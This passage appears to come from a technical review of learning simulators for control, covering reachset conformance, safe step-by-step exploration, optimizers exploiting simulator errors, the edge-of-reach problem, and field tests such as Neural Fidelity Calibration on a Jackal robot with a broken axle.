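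Tonini and colleagues suggest widening the intervals until they contain 95% of held-out data. This corrects the intervals where the held-out data lie, which may not be where the optimizer goes next. The engineers no longer have to follow the optimizer from state to state, but they do have to justify the assumed L or kernel for all the gaps between their measurements. That may be reasonable for air resistance, which changes gradually with speed, but it is harder for a foot that either grips or slips.

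### Checking that the model contains the system's behavior

Conformance checking starts from a model that predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one, such as "0.8x plus or minus 0.1" for the cart. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce, at every time step and for every test case (a starting state with a planned sequence of inputs). This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety results to transfer from the model to the system, so if the model cannot reach an unsafe output, neither can the system.

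Engineers can make a model conform to their data by enlarging its uncertainty until its reachable sets contain every measurement. If they enlarge it too much, the invariance test fails, as it did for the cart at 0.3. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) therefore look for the uncertainty that gives the smallest reachable sets that still contain every measurement.

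They also cover stricter kinds of conformance. Suppose a pendulum gets one unknown nudge and then stays where it is, so that two successive measurements read either (a, a) or (−a, −a). A model that produces only (a, −a) and (−a, a) is reachset-conformant because it has the same reachable sets at each time step, but it can't reproduce either real sequence. Trace conformance rules out this model by requiring whole sequences to match, and simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match. The reachable sets of a system's states are enough to prove that it stays in V.

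Finite data cannot certify conformance for every possible test case, so Lützow and colleagues prove a probability instead. If the model has d adjustable sizes of uncertainty and they fit it to n measured runs, it will contain a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

For a pendulum with five sizes and 500 runs, this is 99%. For the particular model fitted, the probability is at least 95%, with confidence above 99.9999%. Neither result requires a smoothness constant or a kernel. In a simulated check of the stronger bound at 99% confidence, 5 of 2,400 fitted models fell below it; the theory allows about 24.

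But the bound holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the measured ones. Lützow and colleagues note that if engineers design their test cases, the guarantee applies to the distribution of designed tests, not to later operation. Each new optimized policy produces another distribution, so the bound does not cover it until the engineers have collected runs with that policy.

A probability per run is also weaker than a bound that holds at every step. If the model misses 5% of runs, it has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent runs.

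*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines reachable sets with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set intervals that contain a new error with a chosen probability. The aim is to avoid restrictive assumptions such as smoothness constants or Gaussian processes. But standard conformal prediction assumes that new data are interchangeable with the held-out data, and an optimizer can break that assumption.

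### Enlarging the region step by step

An invariant region is a safe place to collect data, and the data may justify a larger region. Suppose again that the cart's error is at most 0.1 in V and changes by at most 1 per meter. At a distance |x| beyond the edge, it is then at most 0.1 + (|x| − 1). The region |x| ≤ c is invariant if

0.8c + 0.1 + (c − 1) ≤ c, which means c ≤ 1.125.

The engineers can therefore let the cart go out to 1.125 meters before measuring the error there. If they measure it and it is still at most 0.1, they can use the same calculation to extend the region to 1.28 meters.

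Berkenkamp and colleagues developed an early version of this for learned policies. They describe the safe region with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step that starts below a certain height goes downhill, the system stays below that height and eventually reaches the target. Since the dynamics are uncertain, they require even the worst plausible next state to be lower than the current one. They check this on a grid and add a margin, based on Lipschitz constants, for the states between grid points.

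The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest region that passes this check. Within that region, it measures at the state and action where the model is most uncertain, choosing only among those from which every plausible next state stays in the region. It then updates the model and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no measurement takes the system out of the truly safe region. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the method has found at least as much of the safe region as an idealized explorer that starts from the same place and is given the dynamics there to within a chosen tolerance.

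They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region. But they fixed β at 2 because the theoretical intervals were so wide. This gives high confidence for each state separately, not for all states together, so the experiment doesn't have the full guarantee of the theorem.

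Other methods certify plans. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) requires each plan to end in a known safe set, so that a safe action always exists. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar condition to explore without ever resetting the system. The system may leave the safe set for a while, as long as its plan obeys all safety limits and leads back under every dynamics model consistent with the data. If it finds no better plan on the way, it can follow the old one back.

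Prajapat and colleagues also prove that this exploration ends. Each round has to visit a state where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold t, and such a visit provides at least a certain amount of information. For common kernels, the total information available grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so these visits cannot continue forever. The number of rounds n satisfies

n / (β² × I) ≤ C/t²,

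where I is the most information that n rounds can provide, β is the multiplier from before (both depend on n), and C is a constant. If the engineers halve the threshold, the limit on the number of rounds at least quadruples. They cannot make the final tolerance arbitrarily small if the system is noisy.

A second algorithm explores only as far as the task requires. It calculates an optimistic score, the best possible under any plausible model, and a pessimistic score that a safe plan should achieve under every plausible model. When the two scores are close enough, it stops and returns the safe plan. Its guarantee applies to the last policy, unlike DAgger's. The guarantee requires the statistical assumptions above, a known safe set to start from, and a model that is already accurate inside that set. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) applies step-by-step expansion to random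 dynamics, starting from controls known to be safe and to return the system to a state where it can start again.

In simulations by Tonini and colleagues, the certified region grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds, and the system never violated a limit. Nearly all the growth came in the fourth round, when the model's error fell by about 80%. After that, the region's size fluctuated by only a few percent. In the first three rounds, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of test points. The system stayed safe during those rounds even though the statistical assumption behind the certificate was false, so the lack of violations is weak evidence for the certificate.

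### Penalizing and stopping simulated runs

Many systems have too many dimensions for these proofs. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from fixed datasets, uses a softer version that discourages the optimizer from leaving the data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, cite two well-known methods from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the simulator is uncertain:

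penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u is an estimate of uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends a simulated run, with a large negative reward, when it enters a region where the simulator is too uncertain. The negative reward matters in tasks where every step has a cost, because ending a run early would otherwise improve its score.

A large enough penalty does give a guarantee. Let P(π) be the total discounted penalty that policy π collects in the simulator. By the simulation lemma, P(π) is at least as large as the value gap of π if the penalty at each state and action is at least h − 1 times the one-step error, measured as total variation. The optimizer picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalized score, so for any other policy π′,

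J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − P(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − P(π′) ≥ J(π′) − 2P(π′).

This bound contains only the penalty of π′, not the coverage constant of π̂ that appears in the bound for a simulator fitted once. The optimized policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the penalty is small.

The guarantee requires a penalty so large that it makes the optimizer extremely cautious. In the two-region example, with an error of 0.5 in R and a horizon of ten, the penalty in R would be 4.5 per step, while the reward per step is at most 1. Suppose one policy scores 0.7 per step without entering R, and another scores 0.9 but spends 40% of its time there. The penalty lowers the second policy's score to about −0.9, even if the errors in R make no difference to its real score. With a weaker penalty of 0.25 per step in R, the second policy would score 0.8 and the optimizer would choose it, but the guarantee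 would no longer hold.

The guarantee also requires u to reflect the true error, but disagreement between networks can be several times too small. Some experiments suggest that penalties may help for reasons unrelated to detecting the simulator's errors.

Frauenknecht and colleagues' Infoprop stops a simulated run if it leaves the trusted region, where the networks' disagreement is low, or if its accumulated uncertainty exceeds a limit. Their bound on how much the simulator overestimates a policy's performance depends on the length of the runs and the worst one-step error inside the trusted region, so errors outside that region do not affect the bound.

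Ending a simulated run does not stop a real machine from leaving the trusted region. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore also describe Dyna-SAuR, which counts leaving that region as a failure. It trains a filter that replaces a risky action with the nearest one that avoids both real failures and uncertain states. The filter has no rigorous guarantee, but it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures.

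### What the optimizer never finds

An optimizer that has to stay in V cannot find a better policy outside it. V can grow, but only with data from its edge, which a cautious policy may not provide. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns from expert demonstrations. A policy that avoids uncertain states spends its real trials where the simulator is already accurate, so the uncertain states nearby stay uncertain. If a disturbance then pushes the system into one of them, the simulator has little data on how to recover.

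RECON, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains a separate policy to explore. This explorer seeks states where the simulator is uncertain but the main policy can still return to behavior like the expert's. In a 500-step trial, the explorer controls 150 steps and the main policy controls the rest. Users deploy only the main policy. Chen and colleagues report better imitation from the same amount of data on simulated benchmarks. However, RECON checks whether the main policy can recover by running it in the same uncertain simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts a recovery, the explorer may enter a state from which the main policy can't return. Prajapat and colleagues guard against this by requiring a safe return under every plausible model, which takes more computation and stronger assumptions.

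Even perfect exploration at the edge may not reach every safe region. Suppose the cart's error is 0.1 out to 1.2 meters, then rises steadily to 0.3 at 1.4 meters and stays there. The engineers still know only that the error changes by at most 1 per meter. Their region grows from 1 meter to 1.125, then to 1.28, and stops at 1.375, because any further extension might let the cart escape. Yet the region |x| ≤ 1.5 is invariant, since 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. To prove this, the engineers would have to measure the error beyond 1.375 meters, and they can't send the cart there without giving up the guarantee.

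Prajapat and colleagues state the same limitation in their theorem, which guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies. A robot might walk safely and run safely but fall at every speed in between, and a method that starts from walking and executes only safe policies would never find the running gait. Engineers could start a second region around that gait, but they would need a running policy they already knew to be safe.

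## Experiments in which the true dynamics are known

The proofs in the last two sections depend on quantities that engineers cannot observe on a real machine, such as the coverage constant of a policy that nobody has run yet. Researchers can measure such quantities by replacing the real machine with a program and training a second program, the simulator, to imitate the first. The learning method uses only the transitions it collects, but the researchers can put the "real" system into any state, repeat an action as often as they like and measure the one-step error there. They can also run any policy in both programs and calculate its value gap.

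With this design, if an optimized policy fails, the researchers can give the optimizer the true dynamics in place of the simulator and see whether the failure goes away, which is impossible with a physical machine.

The drawback is that these experiments are easier than simulating a physical machine. The "real" system is a program that contains only the physics somebody wrote down. Its gears don't wear, and the simulator usually uses the same state variables as the program.

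### Fitting once or refitting, on a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover for 20 seconds while random forces and torques disturbed the aircraft. The other was to fly four full turns of the nose-in funnel, a maneuver in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing at the axis.

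Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger with fitting the simulator to data from a fixed source. Both methods received the same number of measurements, so any advantage had to come from where the measurements were taken. The exploration data came from one of three sources: points along the planned path with a little noise added, flights by an expert controller, or flights by the same expert with noise in its controls. The fixed method took all its data from the chosen source, while DAgger took half from that source and half from its own latest policy. Each round added 100 measurements for hovering and 500 for the funnel. The experiments ran for 50 to 100 rounds and were repeated with 20 random seeds.

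DAgger did better than the fixed method with every source in both tasks. In each hovering test, the fixed method performed well with only one of the three sources, and an engineer would not have known in advance which to choose. DAgger eventually performed well with all of them.

In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late. The simulator predicted the next state from the current state and action alone, so no choice of parameters could represent the delay. DAgger still learned to hover with this misspecified model class.

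Ross and Bagnell derived the expert controller from the true dynamics by calculating their exact slopes at the hovering state, which gives the best possible linear model for small movements. DAgger also used a linear model, fitted to data, and its policy eventually outperformed the expert. Ross and Bagnell explain that the disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from the hovering state, to where the exact slopes no longer described its motion well. DAgger had instead fitted its model to the states that its policies visited.

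They also tested an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng that uses expert data only in the first round and then adds data from the optimized policies. It improved on its first policy but then plateaued, in both the funnel and hovering. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to a lack of fresh exploration data. Their theorem also requires such data.

These results measure flight costs and do not show where the simulator was inaccurate, so the explanations in terms of visited states remain inferences. The experiment also imposed no penalty for failed flights. In the hovering task, a training flight ended when the helicopter strayed too far, whereas a real helicopter would have needed rescuing.

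### Sending data collection to the errors

Dann and colleagues measured the simulator's error directly. They first illustrated their method with an agent that must cross a square from left to right. A wall divides the square, with a gap a tenth of the square's height. Wind in the gap pushes the agent downward at up to half the agent's top speed. Random exploration rarely enters the gap, but every successful route goes through it. After the first fit, the critic estimated high error at the wall and in the gap. In the next rounds, the method collected data mostly there, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

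The next experiments used five simulated bodies, from a pendulum to a running robot called HalfCheetah with 23 state variables. Each had sensitive regions where its motion changed abruptly, such as when feet struck the ground or joints reached their limits. The initial data deliberately included too little from these regions, as if they came from a controller that avoided difficult states. The test data covered all states and actions evenly. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over five runs, for a simulator fitted only to the initial data and for one also fitted to data chosen with the critic.

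| Body | All states, initial data only | All states, with chosen data | Sensitive regions, initial data only | Sensitive regions, with chosen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The chosen data reduced the error in sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell by more than half, but the average error over all states rose by more than a third. An engineer who compared the two pendulum simulators by average error would have kept the one that was less accurate where the pendulum's motion changes abruptly.

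However, this comparison does not show that the critic chose well. The baseline received no additional data, so some of the improvement may come from having more data, regardless of which states it came from. The HalfCheetah results give reason to suspect this, because the baseline's error was almost the same in sensitive regions as elsewhere, and the chosen data reduced both by the same factor. A stronger test would give the baseline an equal number of additional measurements from random states. The method could also sample any state directly, so it never had to find a way to reach the states it chose.

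Giving the chosen measurements too much weight can reduce the benefit of using them. Dann and colleagues tested different maximum weights on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a maximum weight of 3 and 0.119 with a maximum of 10, compared with 0.140 for the baseline. The error also varied much more between runs at the higher maximum. The training loss rose temporarily when harder measurements arrived, then fell again, so a rising loss in the middle of such a cycle may mean only that the data have become harder.

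### A new optimizer in an old simulator

Lower prediction error does not necessarily produce better policies, so Dann and colleagues also trained policies in learned simulators. They used each of two methods to collect a million steps from the "real" system. They then trained a policy from scratch in each method's simulator, with no further real data and no penalty for uncertainty, and measured its score in the real system.

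The methods differed mainly in what the data-collecting policy maximized. This was the task reward in the baseline, and an equal mixture of the task reward and the critic's estimate of the simulator's error in Dann and colleagues' method. Both final simulators had the same architecture and were trained by ordinary likelihood fitting, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data better than the table above does.

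The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. With the error-seeking data, the new policies came close to the best possible score in all four, but with the reward-seeking data they succeeded only at balancing the pole.

The baseline had plenty of data. Two numbers describe a pendulum's motion and one describes its control, so a grid with 100 values for each has a million cells, one for every step collected. But the data were presumably concentrated in too few of those cells. Suppose the collecting policy learns to swing the pendulum up in 50 steps and balance it for the remaining 150. From then on, three quarters of its data come from a nearly upright pendulum. A new policy starts with the pendulum hanging down and tries swings that the collecting policy stopped using long ago or never tried. The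 collecting policy's early runs help, but they cover only the mistakes that policy made.

So even data from a capable optimizer may not cover the states that the next optimizer visits. This matters for the regress because engineers often reuse a simulator for a new task or with a better search method, and validating it along the old optimizer's path gives little evidence of its accuracy along the new optimizer's path.

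The experiment doesn't show that the error-seeking method is better than DAgger, though. The baseline's collector learned from real rewards, so its training did not steer it toward states that only the simulator overrated. DAgger runs the policy that scores best in the simulator, and would have encountered those states. Dann and colleagues also did not refit the simulator to the new policy's data and optimize again. They showed that a simulator can survive one new optimizer on tasks with few state variables, but not whether it would survive a different reward.

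### Failure with a perfect simulator

All of this assumes that simulator errors are the cause when a policy scores well in simulation and badly in reality. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and keeping the rest of the method unchanged. If simulator errors were the only problem, the policies should have improved.

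Instead, the scores fell by 84% or more on five of nine datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed data. They fell by 22% and 31% on two others and barely changed on the remaining two. The table shows the scores for three simulated robots on datasets that include expert behavior. The last column gives the results of a correction Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | Learned simulator | True dynamics | True dynamics, corrected method |
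|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the way these methods save simulation time and limit accumulated error. They don't simulate a whole run. They start from a state in the dataset, simulate a few steps, and use a neural network Q to estimate the score that would follow. The network learns from each simulated step with the update

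Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The estimate at s therefore depends on the estimate at s′. Normally this is harmless, because s′ appears as the starting point of some other step, and an update there corrects its estimate.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a short simulated run but no policy can reach it sooner. The method uses the network's estimate for such a state but never updates it. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states, and the optimizer begins to steer toward such edge-of-reach states.

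The estimates can then grow without limit. Suppose C is the last state before the edge, D lies just beyond it, and the network's value for D is always 1.2 times its value for C. With γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the value of C by at least 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 updates, it has grown by a factor of about 2,200. A single measured reward at D could start to correct this, but the simulated runs always stop before one is measured.

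Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a world where a point moves around a plane. They gave the method the true dynamics but stopped each run after 10 of the 30 steps. The policy improved at first, then began to head for the edge and eventually ignored the reward. The method succeeded when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which were only 0.4% of the states.

Their correction for realistic problems, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. The networks' estimates tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest is conservative there. RAVL succeeded when given the true dynamics, and with learned simulators it roughly matched the best earlier methods.

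This also explains why the earlier methods could succeed. Their uncertainty penalties tend to be largest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties rose with the disagreement between value networks. They conclude that the penalties had been accidentally suppressing faulty value estimates. With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties vanished and the value estimates exploded.

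A better simulator can produce a worse policy without containing any new error for the optimizer to exploit. An engineer who repeatedly refits the simulator might mistake this failure for another exploited error and collect more data, which would reduce the uncertainty penalty further and make the policy even worse.

One partial check doesn't require the true dynamics. In the benchmark tests, the rewards in simulated runs stayed below 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of such rewards is less than 1,000 even over an endless run, so the simulator's rewards cannot explain a value estimate above 1,000. The rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the estimates that Sims and colleagues observed.

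Sims and colleagues note that learned simulators for these benchmarks are already very accurate, which leaves edge-of-reach states as the main problem. But not every failure has this cause. In Dann and colleagues' experiment, the same optimizer succeeded in one simulator and failed in the other, so the difference must come from the simulators. The four-legged robot described earlier is also a different case, because its optimizer scored complete runs and had no value network.

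### Planning only a few steps ahead

Some methods limit exploitation by relying less on the simulator. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that looks only three steps ahead. It takes five sequences of actions from a learned policy, adjusts them to raise their predicted score, and executes the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the real state and plans again. Each decision takes 15 evaluations of the simulator, compared with 9,216 for the planner it replaces in TD-MPC2, an existing method. On 24 simulated control tasks, it could outperform planners that search much more widely.

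A search that stays close to a learned policy has fewer opportunities to find an exploitable error, and three steps leave little time for errors to accumulate. But a value network has to estimate everything after the third step. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates these values. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to

(mean of the value estimates) × (standard deviation of the value estimates),

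taken over several value networks. With their weight of 0.01, estimates that average 100 with a standard deviation of 10 lead to a penalty of 10. Multiplying by the mean lets the same weight serve tasks with different reward scales. It also assumes that values are positive, since a negative mean would turn the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty.

Throughout training, TD-MPC2 collects data with its planner and refits the simulator, repeating the cycle of optimizing, testing and refitting. Researchers judge it by the scores it reaches. A high score is evidence that the planner and simulator work well together on that task, but it doesn't establish that the simulator could work well with a different planner, or with the same planner looking thirty steps ahead.

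### Repairing a simulator by comparing imagined runs

Refitting a simulator normally requires new measurements from the real system. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) explore an alternative in which people watch two simulated runs and choose the more realistic one. This may not require skill at the task itself, since someone who could not fly a helicopter may still notice when an object passes through a wall.

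People comparing simulated runs must be asked which one is more realistic. If one simulated robot reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around it, a person asked which run is better might choose the first and reinforce the error.

The training method treats the simulator as a predictor of these choices. If L(A) and L(B) are the probabilities that the simulator gives to the motions in runs A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

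L(A) / (L(A) + L(B)).

If the simulator assigns the run through the wall four times the probability of the run around it, it predicts only a 20% chance that the person will correctly choose the run around the wall. When the person does choose it, training raises the probability that the simulator assigns to that run.

A choice between two runs contains much less information than a measured transition. In small puzzle worlds, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million choices to reach an error comparable to that from a thousand measured transitions. RENEW reduces the number of choices needed by starting the imagined runs in states where the simulators in an ensemble make different predictions.

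They tested the repair on mazes, using simulators they had trained on too few transitions. Each simulator received 1,600 choices. The share of transitions it predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in mazes of 10 by 10 cells, and from 87.9% to 94.9% in mazes of 20 by 20 cells. When the runs started in random states, the share reached 93.2% in both sizes of maze.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 choices on runs with random starts increased the average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that fitting to inaccurate imagined runs can overwrite correct predictions. If so, after each repair engineers need to recheck the region they had already validated as well as the one they meant to fix.

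In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics made the choices instead of people. It compared each predicted transition with the correct one, so it was not subject to fatigue and detected errors that a person might miss. The results also measure prediction accuracy rather than resistance to exploitation. In the 10 by 10 mazes, about one transition in 36 was still wrong after the repair, and a planner searching for the shortest route can exploit a single false gap in a wall.

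### Atoms, where a calculation can check any state

Atomic simulation is a practical field in which researchers come close to knowing the true dynamics. A learned interatomic potential is a fast simulator that predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Its calibration data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are far slower but can be run on almost any arrangement of a modest number of atoms without first putting a physical system into that state.

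Active learning uses this to collect data where the search goes. Researchers simulate the atoms' motion, or search for stable arrangements, with the current potential. They flag arrangements where the extrapolation grade or the disagreement between several potentials exceeds a threshold. They then run the quantum calculation on those arrangements, add the results to the data, refit the potential and continue. They usually stop when a long simulation produces no more flags.

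A small calculation shows how errors can reappear along the way. Let two atoms at distance r have the true energy

E(r) = 4 × (1/r¹² − 1/r⁶),

a textbook formula whose lowest value is −1, at r = 1.12. The initial data are the energies at distances 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The potential is the simplest polynomial that passes through all the data, and the search picks the distance between 0.9 and 2.5 with the lowest predicted energy. Each round adds the true energy at that distance and refits.

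| Round | Distance chosen | Predicted energy | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.77 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −28.27 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 2.31 | −1.50 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.26 | −1.01 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 1.18 | −0.91 | −0.93 |
| 6 | 1.14 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

In the first round, the search pushes the atoms so close together that in reality they repel each other strongly. Refitting the polynomial to correct this makes it swing downward at the other end of the range. At distance 2.5, its prediction falls from −0.67 to −28.27, although the true energy there is almost zero. This is the largest error in the table. After that, the error shrinks with each choice, and by the sixth round the search is close to the true optimum.

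The potential itself is still inaccurate. In the sixth round, it predicts an energy of −0.64 at distance 2.17, where the true value is −0.04. The search doesn't settle in this false dip because the predicted energy near 1.14 is lower. But a chemist who used the same potential to look for a second, looser bond would find one at 2.17 that doesn't exist.

This example could settle quickly because it has one variable, a limited range and a model that can fit every new point exactly. Real potentials describe many atoms, and polynomials are especially erratic models. Researchers can prevent some of the worst errors by building in a repulsive force at short distances, which would have ruled out the choice made in the first round.

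The usual stopping rule relies on the flags, so if the extrapolation grade or the ensemble misses an error, a simulation can finish without flags and still be wrong. Here researchers can run a better test by also applying the quantum calculation to a random sample of unflagged arrangements. If 300 independent samples contain no unacceptable error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged arrangements in that simulation have one. A higher temperature or a different search would produce other arrangements and require a new sample.

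Even then, the sample tests only whether the potential agrees with the quantum calculation. For most materials that calculation is itself an approximation, and a search can favor an arrangement because of errors the potential learned from the calculation. Detecting those errors requires a laboratory measurement.

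## Refitting simulators on physical machines with data from the optimized policy

Trials on physical machines are slow and can cause damage, so engineers in five published cases used little or no new data to correct the simulator. None of the studies reports how the policy changed over more than two rounds of refitting.

### A robot that refits its simulator while it drives

Neural Fidelity Calibration (NFC), first released in 2025, automates the whole cycle. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) tests it on the Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, with a broken front-left axle. The robot had to follow a figure-eight course on laboratory floors and on outdoor ground with snow, mud and wet grass. Its policy set the forward and turning speeds from the robot's motion, the next waypoint and a map of ground heights built from its sensor data. Yu and Liu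 first optimized the policy in simulation over a broad range of physical parameters. NFC then corrected both the simulator and the policy as the robot drove.

A wrong prediction may come from a wrong parameter, such as the friction of a wheel on snow. It may also come from an effect that the simulator leaves out, or from a faulty map. NFC therefore splits the real motion into

next state = f(state, action; ψ, terrain) + g(state, action; terrain) + noise.

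Here f is the ordinary simulator and ψ denotes its parameters. For the Jackal, ψ consists of 13 numbers: the masses of the body and wheels, and the damping and friction of each wheel. The term g is the residual, the part of the motion that f predicts incorrectly even with the right parameters. NFC also estimates a correction to the map, which has 128 × 128 points.

Suppose the robot climbs a bank more slowly than predicted because the map understates the slope. If engineers could adjust only the parameters, they might lower the friction to match the observed speed, and the simulator would be wrong on level ground too. With a separate correction for the terrain, they can leave the friction unchanged.

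To estimate all these quantities, Yu and Liu drew parameters and errors at random and simulated up to a million two-second runs. They then trained a neural network to infer from a run which values could have produced it. The network returns a range of plausible values. Yu and Liu argue that a single best fit would overfit, because the real data are scarce and no setting of an imperfect simulator fully reproduces them.

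The residual can't represent every missing effect. In the training runs, errors in the robot's motion consisted of a constant bias and random noise, and errors in the terrain stayed within 0.1 meters. NFC could only approximate an effect that took another form, such as a loose wheel catching once per turn. The corrected simulator's model class may therefore still be misspecified.

### How an anomaly starts a round

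The robot refits its simulator only when its behavior looks abnormal. A second network compares the latest two seconds of driving with a normal reference run and scores how different the dynamics seem. Yu and Liu trained it on pairs of simulated runs, some with the same parameters and some with different ones. They set the alarm threshold so that 99% of normal pairs in simulation would fall below it. Each alarm starts one round:

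1. NFC infers plausible parameters and residuals from the latest two seconds.
2. It sets up many parallel simulators with samples of these values.
3. The optimizer fine-tunes the policy in them, which takes about 0.2 seconds.
4. The robot drives on with the new policy while the inference network trains on the new simulated runs.

In tests where a second physics engine stood in for reality, the detector caught 97% of abnormal windows on flat ground and 80% on rough ground. It raised false alarms in 1% of normal windows on flat ground and up to 7% on rough ground. In the field it flagged all 2,160 recorded trajectories, but the axle was broken in every trial, so this result doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms with an intact axle. The detector may also miss a fault that develops slowly, because the dynamics barely change within two seconds.

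DAgger pools the data from every round, while NFC infers the parameters from only the latest window. Pooling would be a mistake here, because data from before the axle broke no longer describe the robot. But without pooling, the proof for DAgger does not apply, and a later round can undo an earlier one. Yu and Liu note that changes to the policy persist. If the robot moves from snow back to a dry floor, NFC can re-estimate the friction, but that alone does not restore the policy's earlier behavior.

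NFC also gives the optimizer some influence over the simulator. When the inferred values are very uncertain, some simulated robots slide uncontrollably and others get stuck, and the policy learns little from either. Yu and Liu therefore train what they call a hallucination policy, which moves each sampled value toward the average of the samples:

value used = average + k × (sampled value − average), with 0 < k ≤ 1.

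Both policies maximize the same simulated score, so k will tend to favor conditions in which the robot does well. This could encourage model exploitation, but only to a limited extent, because the hallucination policy chooses k without seeing the sampled value and so can't remove only the slippery simulators. It can still narrow the range until the driving policy never trains on the most slippery ground that the data allow. Yu and Liu state that the mechanism has no guarantee based on confidence bounds.

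### Field results with a broken axle

Yu and Liu tested each controller nine times in each of four laboratory and three outdoor scenarios. Every controller completed all its laboratory laps, so their success rates differ only outdoors. The table compares NFC with a version that corrects only the parameters, a policy fine-tuned directly on real data, and TD-MPC2, which refits a learned simulator to real data. Path length is relative to the course and covers successful laps only. Jerk measures how abruptly the robot's turning changes.

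| Controller | Success outdoors | Relative path length | Turning jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | 70% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| NFC without residuals | 52% | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Policy fine-tuned on real data only | 26% | 3.7 | 27.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 41% | 2.7 | 9.0 |

Each controller made 27 outdoor runs, so the success rates in the first three rows correspond to 19, 14 and 7 successful laps. The 12-lap gap between NFC and direct fine-tuning is very unlikely to be chance. The five-lap gap credited to the residuals is weaker evidence, since two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The smoother driving and shorter paths also support the benefit of the residuals, although even NFC's successful laps were about twice as long as the course.

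The inferred parameters were plausible. The damping of the front-left wheel averaged zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely, and the friction of all four wheels averaged 0.4 on snow. But Yu and Liu could not measure the true parameters or residuals outdoors, so they judged the corrections by how well the policy drove. They caution that several combinations of parameters and residuals may explain the same short run. Good driving is therefore only indirect evidence that the simulator had become accurate in the states the policy visited.

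Yu and Liu do not report how many rounds each run took. Since each window lasts two seconds, a one-minute lap could trigger up to 30 rounds. They also do not report whether the alarms or the corrections became smaller during a lap. Such a decrease would be the most direct evidence that the cycle was settling.

### Learning where to trust an unchanged simulator

Evolutionary robotics has an older method that uses real trials without refitting the simulator. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux call it the transferability approach and describe it in the same work as the four-legged robot whose best simulated gaits failed on the floor. Engineers run a few gaits on the real robot and measure how far each result differs from the simulator's prediction. They fit a second model to these differences to predict how well simulation and reality will agree for untested gaits. The optimizer then searches for gaits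 that score well in the simulator and have high predicted agreement.

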